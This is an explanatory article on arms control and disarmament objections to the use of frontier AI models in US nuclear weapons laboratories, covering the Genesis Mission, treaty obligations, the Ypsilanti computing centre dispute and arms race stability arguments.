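# Arms Control and Nonproliferation Objections to AI in Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

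## What the weapons laboratories do and what AI they have received

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear warheads at three national laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Since 2025, scientists there have had frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems that private companies build, on classified computers. In 2026, the agency that oversees the laboratories said it wants AI to improve warhead designs and speed up production. Disarmament groups and arms control scholars object that using AI in this way accelerates the renewal of nuclear arsenals, conflicts with a treaty duty to pursue disarmament, and may look like escalation to Russia and China. Officials and companies reply that AI keeps deterrence credible, makes nuclear tests unnecessary, and reduces nuclear danger.

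### The laboratories after nuclear testing

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, separate from the missile or aircraft that carries it. Chemical explosives compress a plutonium core, called the pit, and start a fission reaction. In a thermonuclear warhead, that reaction drives a second, much larger release of energy. Los Alamos and Livermore design this nuclear package. Sandia engineers most of the surrounding parts, including the arming and firing systems and the devices that prevent an accidental explosion. Contractors operate all three laboratories for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Department of Energy that also runs the production plants. The missiles, submarines and bombers belong to the Defense Department, and a joint committee, the Nuclear Weapons Council, coordinates the two departments' plans.

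Until 1992 the laboratories could check a design by exploding it. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests from 1945 to 1992, as Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992, and in 1996 President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. The Senate voted it down in 1999, and it has never entered into force. But the moratorium held into 2026, despite President Trump's social media posts about a return to testing.

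Plutonium decays, and explosives and plastics change with age. Without nuclear tests, the laboratories cannot set off a decades-old warhead to show that it still works, so they rely on stockpile stewardship, which combines inspection, experiment and simulation. Technicians take sample warheads apart. Physicists run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026) describes a Los Alamos facility where giant X-ray machines make high-speed films of mock weapon materials as they implode. Other staff check simulation codes against these results and the records of the old tests. Each year the three laboratory directors report whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, and whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any doubt.

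This work takes a lot of computing. Los Alamos has sought out the fastest machines since its scientists used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to study whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing, told Vox that in simulation, staff can now "take a weapon and give it the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways.

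Stewardship began as a way to keep old warheads working, but a code that predicts how a warhead behaves after thirty years can also help predict how it would behave with a new explosive or a redesigned part. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, suggested to Vox that AI might help find an explosive that does not react when dropped, or components that are easier to manufacture. That is already warhead modernization, a term that covers everything from replacing aged parts to fielding new designs. According to a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, NNSA uses AI both to build "digital twins", computer replicas of existing weapons that help analysts study ageing, and to accelerate the development of weapons. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a given calculation serves maintenance or development,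 which is the source of much of the dispute.

### The treaty bargain and the state of the arsenals

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

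The laboratories received the AI models at a poor moment for the disarmament half of that bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed both sides to improve their warheads, so even in full force it would not have restricted the work now in dispute.

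China's arsenal is growing fastest. The Pentagon estimated that China had passed 600 warheads by 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Both figures are far below the American and Russian stockpiles, which together make up nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads. Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles and developed new types of delivery system, and North Korea continues to build weapons.

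The United States is replacing or modernizing nearly every component of its strategic forces, at a cost of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. The money pays for land-based missiles, submarines and their missiles, bombers, cruise missiles and gravity bombs, along with plants for making warheads and pits. Los Alamos, which has around 18,000 employees, has resumed making pits. Brandon Williams (2026), NNSA's administrator, wrote in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the agency's leaders want to speed up the planned upgrades and also devise weapons "beyond the program of record", which is the set of warhead projects that the government has formally approved and funded.

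### How the models reached the laboratories

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI committed to installing one of its "o-series" reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The model would run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built with Nvidia chips, and researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share the machine. OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, and promised a "careful and selective review of use cases". Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentioned warhead design. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) separately announced that Venado would move to a classified network.

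In May, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative under armed guard brought the weights of o3, then a leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without a connection to the company. Los Alamos needed to run o3 this way because its computers have no link to the wider internet.

At first, scientists used the model for many kinds of research. The laboratory then moved Venado to the secure network, which cut off several of those projects. Vox dates the move to August 2025, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only that it happened "earlier this year" when it announced on 28 August that o3 was running on the classified machine. The laboratory said future uses would include studies of plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then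 NNSA's acting administrator, said the agency was using its computers to support AI in analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and running facilities. Vox gave a more direct reason for the move, reporting that it allowed scientists to use the system for weapons research.

Users ask the model questions from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT, and Grider was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it. Researchers at the laboratory told Vox that they increasingly use AI to generate hypotheses, such as candidate compounds or materials for testing. Vox also described the records of the old nuclear tests as "training data" for AI, which may be misleading. OpenAI and Los Alamos announced only that the model runs on the classified system, not that anyone had retrained it on test records, and a model can work with such records by receiving them as input.

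In July 2025, Livermore extended Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to its entire staff for research in fields including nuclear deterrence, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025). NNSA and Anthropic also worked together on software to detect dangerous nuclear conversations with a chatbot.

That relationship ran into trouble early in 2026 because of a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months, as Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the technology.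 In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). The Pentagon had meanwhile signed agreements with seven other companies to run models on its own classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Those agreements are separate from the arrangements at the weapons laboratories.

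### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The programme links the supercomputers, data and staff of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories through AI, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order compares the effort with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vox put the initial budget at $320 million. By July 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) described it as a $5 billion programme.

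Much of Genesis has no direct connection with warheads. The Department of Energy had selected 297 projects by October 2026 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Horwath reported that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. But by Scientific American's count, seven of the programme's 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Williams lists better warhead designs, new strategic materials and faster production among its purposes.

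In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). These were loose commitments. OpenAI's memorandum, for example, set up a framework for sharing information and left specific projects to later agreements, as the company explained in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Anthropic said its partnership would cover energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity.

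In July 2026, OpenAI offered $4 million worth of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 Genesis researchers, and early access to selected models for trusted laboratory leaders (*Advancing the next era of national science*, 2026). Google committed $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits the same month. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) says this would include a year of access to its Gemini model for tens of thousands of staff across the department's laboratories. Neither company described this as warhead work, so a company's presence on the Genesis list is weak evidence that its models are used on weapons.

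Other agreements come closer to weapons work. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information at the Secret/Restricted Data level. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which will run both conventional simulations and AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to Vox, one of the two is for weapons research. Vox expected both machines in the summer of 2026, but NNSA now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

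In September 2026, Williams gave the plainest official account of a commercial model's use in this work, describing the design of an experimental flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. NNSA (2026) had presented the vehicle in June as the first demonstration of Genesis. Its designers used "a frontier commercial AI model" under a government licence, with guardrails (built-in limits on what a model will answer) specially configured for national security work. Williams wrote that only the US government can see the model's outputs on the laboratories' isolated computers, but did not name the company that supplied it.

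### Design, command and control, and launch

Public debate tends to conflate three uses of AI that raise different problems. Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that people who hear of AI and nuclear weapons together immediately think of a machine that decides to launch an attack. According to Lin, nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants such a system. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress set a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

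Command and control consists of the people and systems around that decision, which warn of an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a network of more than 200 components, in which some early-warning sensors already use simple forms of AI and decision-support tools are a likely next step. In a crisis, a model may present a false report with confidence, or an officer with only minutes to judge may defer to the model. The Anthropic dispute touched on command and control when the company and the Pentagon argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming nuclear missile, a question unrelated to warhead design.

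The weapons laboratories design and maintain warheads, work that takes years and gives people time to check results. The memo therefore rates AI models of warhead ageing as a lower operational risk, but warns that an insecure model could leak weapons data. Williams similarly distinguishes designing and building warheads, where AI can serve "virtuously", from decisions on their use, which belong to the president alone.

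Both judgements concern what happens if AI errs or takes over a human decision. The arms control objections mostly concern models that work well while people stay in charge. A reliable assistant that helped the laboratories produce better warheads sooner would satisfy Williams's test and the memo's, but it would strengthen the arms control objections.

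## The disarmament advocates' case

Advocates of nuclear abolition base their argument on the NPT's promise of disarmament. They argue that improving warheads moves away from that promise, and that AI makes the improvement faster and cheaper. In their view, whoever supplies the AI shares responsibility for the warheads. They therefore want companies and universities to stop supplying it, or to supply it only for dismantling warheads and verifying that other states have dismantled theirs.

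Few objectors make all of these arguments. International groups appeal to the promise to disarm, but their writing about AI is usually about command and control. Groups based near the laboratories worry that AI will speed up warhead work, but they mostly ask the government for disclosure and oversight. Calls for a supplier to withdraw are loudest in Michigan, where a township is fighting a computing centre for Los Alamos. Many people there object to the location at least as much as to the weapons.

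### The promise to disarm

Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), published an editorial by Ray Acheson in its *NPT News in Review* in 2026. Acheson wrote that the NPT legally obliges its members to end the arms race and eliminate their arsenals, and sets no conditions that would let them wait for a calmer world. (Lawyers disagree over whether the treaty requires elimination or only negotiation towards it.) At the treaty's review conference that spring, France said it was in full compliance but also mentioned an "upward adjustment" to its arsenal. China criticised American modernization without mentioning its own.

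Acheson also blamed deterrence for the spread of nuclear weapons. When nuclear-armed governments call these weapons essential to their security, others conclude that they need them too, and several European countries now discuss this openly. Acheson wanted governments to build on the treaties and verification methods they already have, and to invest in the institutions of disarmament "instead of those of deterrence". Acheson did not mention the laboratories' AI, but at Los Alamos this would presumably mean moving people and computers from warhead design to dismantlement and verification.

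At the conference, AI came up only in connection with command and control. Negotiators dropped a passage on the subject from the final draft, according to InDepthNews, although only Russia had opposed the wording in earlier drafts. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American group that argues for disarmament on legal grounds, also focuses on command and control. Its *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT* warned that AI could leave nuclear systems open to intrusion or failure, because developers are deploying new capabilities faster than anyone can show that they are safe. Better safety research could in principle meet that objection, but it could not meet an objection to improving warheads at all.

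### Livermore's neighbours

The most detailed objection to AI in a weapons laboratory comes from Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that has monitored Livermore since the 1980s. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a national network of groups near nuclear weapons facilities, also posted the group's 2026 analysis of the Genesis Mission on its site, as *Project Genesis at LLNL*. The network's endorsement gives the analysis more political weight but adds no evidence.

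Tri-Valley CAREs begins its case with Livermore's budget request for 2027, about 89% of which is for nuclear weapons activities. The group therefore considers it natural that most of the laboratory's AI work concerns weapons too. That inference is shaky, because a laboratory that spends most of its budget on weapons can still apply to a science programme with its science projects. In July 2026, Livermore announced that it would lead ten first-phase Genesis projects, in fields such as particle physics, fusion targets, materials and quantum technologies, and take part in 19 others.

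Tri-Valley CAREs is more persuasive when it argues that even basic science may strengthen the staff and machines that the weapons programme relies on. Several of the basic science projects use the same facilities as the weapons programme, including the National Ignition Facility, where lasers create temperatures and densities like those in an exploding nuclear weapon. A team that learns to run laser experiments with AI for fusion research can use the same skills, models and equipment in weapons experiments. The argument is plausible, and it means that sorting Genesis projects into civilian and military will understate what the weapons programme gains. How much it gains is harder to say, and the group offers no estimate.

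Other uses are openly about weapons. The Department of Energy has described using AI to find and test new materials for weapons programmes, make old weapons records searchable, and help with production planning and safety paperwork. Tri-Valley CAREs worries about speeding up these tasks in buildings that contain high explosives and radioactive material. If a model summarises a safety requirement wrongly or relies on an outdated record, workers may get the wrong protective equipment. A schedule that a model has optimised for speed may not allow for maintenance, staffing or waste handling.

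The group also fears that public oversight will fall behind. Neighbours follow the laboratory's work through environmental documents, safety analyses and meeting minutes, which are already slow to appear. If staff come to rely on classified datasets and a contractor's proprietary software, outsiders will see even less of how the laboratory makes decisions. More weapons work could then go ahead with less public scrutiny, even if every model performed perfectly.

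Felicia Ziomek, a Livermore resident, made the arms race argument more forcefully in a letter to a local newspaper that the group republished. She wrote in *Letter to the Editor* that AI could allow the laboratory to "design and modernize nuclear weapons faster", which she considers especially dangerous now that New START has expired. Both Ziomek and Tri-Valley CAREs say that AI could speed up warhead work, but neither claims that it will make warheads cheaper.

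The advocates oppose the laboratory's main purpose, but their demands are modest, and neither Tri-Valley CAREs nor Ziomek asks AI companies to withdraw. Tri-Valley CAREs wants the government to disclose each project's scope, funding, contractors and links to weapons programmes before work proceeds. It also wants independent checks on the models and clear rules on when staff may use them. Ziomek asks for a public explanation and independent safety reviews.

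One likely reason is that neighbours can sue for disclosure. Tri-Valley CAREs, Nuclear Watch New Mexico and other groups sued NNSA over its plan to make plutonium pits at two sites, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the agency had violated environmental law in its planning. A suit against NNSA for failing to disarm would have had no hope of success.

### The ban treaty and its assistance clause

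The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since January 2021, deals directly with suppliers. Article 1 forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess or use nuclear weapons, or to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do so. "Anyone" includes states that have not joined, so a party that helped Los Alamos design a warhead would violate the treaty even though it does not bind the United States. Article 5 requires each party to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by people, or on territory, under its jurisdiction, with criminal penalties where appropriate.

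The treaty binds only the countries that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the treaty does not prevent them from working in the United States with the weapons laboratories. A harder case would arise in a country such as Ireland, which has joined the treaty and where all three have offices. If an employee in Dublin knowingly helped to adapt a model for warhead design, the Irish authorities would have to consider whether that was assistance. But the treaty does not define the word, and it is unclear whether it would cover the sale of a general-purpose model, which the buyer might use for weapons work, payroll or anything else.

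Advocates hold American companies to the same standard on moral grounds, even though the United States has not joined the treaty. They see the treaty as a judgement about the weapons themselves, so if it is wrong for a firm in Dublin to help build them, it is also wrong for one in San Francisco. Focusing on companies is also practical, because campaigners cannot make the United States join but can appeal to a supplier's staff, customers and investors. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the treaty, has long urged banks and pension funds to drop companies that make nuclear weapons.

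Cluster bombs offer a partial precedent. The United States never joined the 2008 convention that bans them, yet Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. Stigma was only partly responsible, since orders had fallen and the White House had held up transfers to Saudi Arabia. AI companies would also be harder to pressure. The laboratories are a small part of the market for their general-purpose products, and an executive who believes that deterrence prevents war will not feel ashamed because a treaty rejects it.

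The treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York, ending on 4 December 2026. The 75 parties attended, along with 46 observers and 26 countries that have signed the treaty but not ratified it, while all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). In their declaration, the parties warned that AI and other new technologies in command-and-control and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". They called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

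The parties also expressed alarm at the modernization of arsenals and the development of new types of weapon. The Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) quoted this part more fully in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* ("From the prohibition of nuclear weapons to their abolition"), reporting that the parties counted the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons among several alarming international developments. That phrase covers the work in dispute at Los Alamos and Livermore. But in the passages that the Associated Press and Kawasaki quoted, the parties treated AI and better warheads as separate problems, and connected AI only with command and control.

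Campaigners around the conference had similar priorities. Speakers at a forum beforehand warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis, according to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. In its summary of the week, reposted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026), ICAN lists AI among the subjects of more than 80 side events and praises the parties for pledging to challenge "the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence". ICAN makes no demand of AI companies there and does not invoke the assistance clause, which would give campaigners a ready argument against them.

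### The Ypsilanti computing centre

In Ypsilanti Township, near Ann Arbor, opponents have come closest to treating a supplier as responsible for warhead work. The University of Michigan plans to build a $1.25 billion computing centre there with Los Alamos. The university is supplying land, financing and a building, whereas OpenAI supplied a model, but the moral question of a supplier's responsibility is much the same.

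The centre would have two parts, one for academics and one for Los Alamos staff working on what the University of Michigan's *U-Michigan announces most advanced AI research complex with historic Los Alamos alliance* (2025) called "critical national security AI challenges". The university later planned 240,000 square feet for the federal building, which will host classified research, and about 50,000 for the academic one. The centre would draw 50 megawatts at first and perhaps 100 later. Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, confirmed that one of the computers would process "secret restricted data" about nuclear weapons, according to Michigan News Source.

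The council of the neighbouring city of Ypsilanti unanimously opposed the project in October 2025. In its resolution, the council drew attention to Los Alamos's weapons work and questioned what part the university would play in it, Planet Detroit reported. The township's leaders at first wanted the university to build at Willow Run, a former industrial site nearby. But on 31 March 2026, after 19 members of the public had spoken, the township board voted unanimously against a Los Alamos facility anywhere in the township, according to The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Township Plans More Action Against Proposed Los Alamos Facility* (2026).

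The university is exempt from local zoning law, so the board asked the local water utility for a moratorium on new services to data centres. The utility imposed one for 12 months in April, according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information*. Democrats in the Michigan House introduced a bill in June to end the university's exemption. In August the university chose a 124-acre site on Textile Road, beside the Huron River.

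Much of the opposition would apply to any large data centre. *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that residents and officials cited noise, generator emissions and risks to the river. The United Tribes of Michigan raised concerns about burial sites. Other objections concern the weapons, but only as a danger to people nearby. Ypsilanti Township officials argue that the centre would be a target in a war, and the township's supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, said that Los Alamos's facility "needs to be on a military base where it can be protected", according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township holding U-M/Los Alamos Center update meeting Wednesday* (2026). Moving the centre to a base would gain an abolitionist nothing, because the computers would still do the same work.

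Some opponents object to the work itself. Before the university's board of regents voted on 19 November, a biochemistry student told the regents that Los Alamos would use 90% of the centre and asked why the university should promote "nuclear warfare". (The federal share is about 83%, according to the university's floor plans.) *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On* (Gault, 2026) also quotes Jay Coghlan, the director of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, who spoke at a township meeting that evening. He called the centre "the clearest example of the pending merger of AI and nuclear weapons" and warned of an alliance of Silicon Valley, the Pentagon and Wall Street.

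The university replies that Los Alamos's weapons research there will be stewardship of the existing stockpile. It promises no plutonium or manufacturing on the site and no support for military operations, and points to the laboratory's work on wildfires, disease and the power grid. Los Alamos sent residents a letter promising not to build nuclear weapons in the township. Coghlan answered, "Duh, yeah", since nobody had expected the laboratory to bring plutonium to Michigan. These assurances address fears of contamination, but the abolitionists object to the calculations, and university staff without clearances could not tell whether the calculations were for old warheads or new ones.

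The regents approved $785 million in construction costs by seven votes to one. Denise Ilitch, who voted for the project, called it an investment in the community, and a representative of the electricians' union welcomed more than 300 local jobs. Paul Brown, who cast the only vote against it, had complained in August that the university was forcing the project on residents "in a way that looks like environmental racism". His complaint was about how the university had treated the township, so the vote is weak evidence of what the regents think of nuclear weapons research.

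Township officials have promised to keep fighting in court. The university expects to start construction in late 2027 and open the centre in 2030 or 2031, but the federal money is not assured. The university's published plan has Los Alamos contributing $300 million, yet the university's president, Domenico Grasso, told Congresswoman Debbie Dingell that the laboratory had not committed any funds. A Los Alamos spokesperson said the classified centre is not in NNSA's budget plans for the coming years, according to Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*.

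### Maintaining warheads and improving them

The obvious reply to all these groups is that the nuclear-armed states are not offering to give up their weapons. They refused to attend the ban treaty's conference. Thousands of warheads will exist for decades whatever campaigners do, and somebody has to prevent accidents with them. If AI can spot a cracked component sooner, people who live near the weapons have as much reason as anyone to want it.

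Advocates can accept most of this, because they distinguish maintaining a warhead from improving it. Tri-Valley CAREs, Nuclear Watch New Mexico and others have long promoted an approach they call curatorship. Laboratory staff would inspect the existing warheads, replace a part only when they had good evidence it was failing, and copy the original as closely as they could. Otherwise they would leave the design alone while the stockpile shrank. The groups argue that this is also the technically cautious choice, because each change takes a warhead further from the version the laboratories tested before 1992 and may eventually give someone a reason to ask for new tests.

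The distinction would permit many uses of AI. A model could compare X-ray images of an old part with its original records, predict when an adhesive will fail, or plan the safe dismantlement of a retired warhead. It could also help with verification. Article 4 of the TPNW, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the parties to designate an international authority to verify that a state has irreversibly eliminated its nuclear weapons programme. Some of the people best able to recognise a real warhead work at the weapons laboratories. The distinction would rule out a model that searches for new warhead designs or helps devise the weapons "beyond the program of record" that Williams wants.

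Some cases would be hard to classify. An explosive that does not react when dropped, one of the ideas Lang raised at Los Alamos, would make a warhead safer but would also change its design. Sometimes the laboratory has to substitute a new material because a factory has stopped making the old one. Under curatorship, the laboratory would change as little as possible in both cases, but that may mean accepting a less safe warhead than it could build.

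An AI company could write a licence that allowed maintenance and dismantlement but forbade new designs. It could not check how the laboratory used the model, because only the government can see the outputs on the isolated computers. The company would have to trust NNSA, whose administrator has said publicly that the agency wants better designs. For an abolitionist, that is a reason to prefer that companies not supply models, at least until someone independent with the necessary clearances can inspect the work.

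## The arms control scholars' case

Arms control scholars generally expect nuclear weapons to exist for decades, even if they hope for eventual abolition. In the meantime, they judge a weapon by its effect on stability and on the chances of future agreements. A safer replacement for an old warhead can pass that test, and even a new design might, if it gave rivals no reason to respond. They worry that rivals cannot see what AI at Los Alamos and Livermore will produce and may prepare for the worst.

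Few scholars have spelled out that worry. Most scholarship on AI and nuclear weapons concerns command and control. Scholars who mention AI in warhead design tend to treat it as a minor risk or even a benefit. The objection to AI in the laboratories therefore rests mainly on an older theory of arms races, which scholars developed for missiles and bombers.

### How a faster laboratory could feed an arms race

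*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), distinguishes crisis stability, in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, from arms race stability, in which no state has an incentive to build up its forces. An AI system that advises a president during an attack could upset crisis stability, while one that helps design warheads years before any attack mostly affects arms race stability.

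Arms races can start without anyone wanting one. In a security dilemma, steps that make one state feel safer make another feel less safe, and the other state responds. Suppose AI cut the time American laboratories need to design a warhead from ten years to five. American officials might intend to use the extra speed only to replace ageing parts, but a later president could use it for something else. A planner in Moscow or Beijing has to allow for that, because American policy can change after one election, while a new missile force takes many years to build.

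The planner also has no good way to measure the capability. Satellites can photograph missile silos, bombers on a runway and submarines in port, but a photograph of the building that houses a supercomputer doesn't show whether the machine is modelling old plutonium or a new warhead. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes a similar point about military AI in general. Rivals can count ships, tanks and even nuclear weapons, but beyond estimating the size of each other's data centres they can learn little about what an AI system can do.

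So the planner has to consider what the laboratories might produce, such as a warhead that is better at destroying buried silos, or one light enough for each missile to carry more of them. Waiting for proof would be risky because countermeasures also take years. The rival might keep more warheads in reserve, move missiles onto mobile launchers, start its own AI design programme, or prepare a test site. Each step is a reasonable precaution, but together they look like a build-up to Washington, and the officials who wanted faster warhead design can cite them as proof that they were right.

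The Cold War shows the danger of such guesses. AI Frontiers cites the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped to settle the question in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had only a handful, but no photograph could settle a dispute about a "design gap". Better information may not have been enough to prevent a buildup anyway, since the United States built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning the truth.

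This argument's weak point is its assumption that the rival believes AI makes a real difference to warheads, and cares about warhead design when it has other things to fear, such as missile defences or sensors that could find its submarines. SIPRI (2026) reports that Chinese experts worry that AI will intensify arms races, but they were discussing military AI in general. A state that already doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack might think faster American design work adds little to the threat it faces.

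### What a limit on warheads misses

A qualitative arms race is a competition to improve weapons rather than to have more of them. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, believes that one has already begun. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) was referring to the money that all nine nuclear-armed states are spending to maintain and upgrade their arsenals, and did not attribute the race to AI.

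Treaties have mostly limited the number of weapons, because numbers are easier to check than quality. Under New START, a warhead on a deployed missile counted as one, whatever its age, explosive power or accuracy, so a state could replace every old warhead with a better one without changing its total. In 2017, the analysts Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated that a new fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of the American ballistic missile force without increasing the number of warheads, mainly by making submarine warheads more effective against hardened targets such as silos. The government had installed the fuze during what it presented as a programme to extend the warheads' lives.

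The ability to field new types quickly is even harder to limit, because it lies in the laboratories and factories and not in the deployed force. Two states might each have 1,550 deployed warheads, but one might need fifteen years to introduce a new type and the other only five. A treaty would treat them as equals. If it lapsed, as New START has, the faster state would have an advantage that the treaty had never measured. Slow design also gives rivals time to notice a new weapon and negotiate about it, and AI could shorten that warning. (It would do so only if the factories could keep up with the designers.)

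A reasonable counterargument is that the United States might need fewer spare warheads if it could design and build replacements quickly. It keeps warheads in reserve partly in case a deployed type develops a fault. In 2006, NNSA proposed a "responsive infrastructure" that would make weapons as needed, so that the country could avoid keeping a larger stockpile of old ones.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) update that proposal in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. They interviewed 32 experts, and they list arms race stability among the possible benefits of commercial innovation. One interviewee imagined a fully digitised weapons complex. Another suggested that digital twins of the production system could help staff find better manufacturing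 methods. This passage is one of the few by arms control specialists that deal directly with how the United States makes warheads, and it is mostly favourable.

One interviewee raised the opposing worry, telling Shaw and colleagues that the central problem in arms race stability is convincing adversaries of "the things we are not going to do". But another interviewee welcomed the chance to make things "on a timescale and cost that shakes our adversaries' calculus", which might bring them to the negotiating table.

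An adversary alarmed by a new weapon might negotiate, or it might copy the weapon. In 1987, four years after the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty that eliminated that class of missile on both sides. But when the United States began deploying missiles with several independently targeted warheads in 1970, the Soviet Union was doing the same within about five years. A faster design process could therefore support smaller arsenals, but probably only alongside a promise of restraint that rivals had some reason to believe.

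Shaw and colleagues interviewed people including Kim Budil, the director of Livermore; Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA; and outside scholars. They did not seek a consensus, and they do not say who made these remarks, so a reader cannot tell whether the enthusiasm for a digitised weapons complex came from someone who had run part of it.

### Where the literature reaches warhead design

Kimball's September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), is typical of the rest of the literature. Kimball warned that AI could shorten the time for human judgement in a crisis and give commanders a narrow range of options. He noted that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals, but did not connect this with AI at the weapons laboratories. Neither danger arises when a physicist uses a model to study explosives, so the editorial is not an argument against that work.

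The same is true of the appeal that Nobel laureates and technologists issued from Rome in July 2026. More than 200 people attended the meeting that produced it, including AI experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Kimball sat on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems with Jason Pruet of OpenAI, a company whose model runs at Los Alamos, but did not mention the laboratories in the prepared speech. IPPNW, a federation of doctors' groups and one of the organisers, also emphasised command and control in its press release, *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

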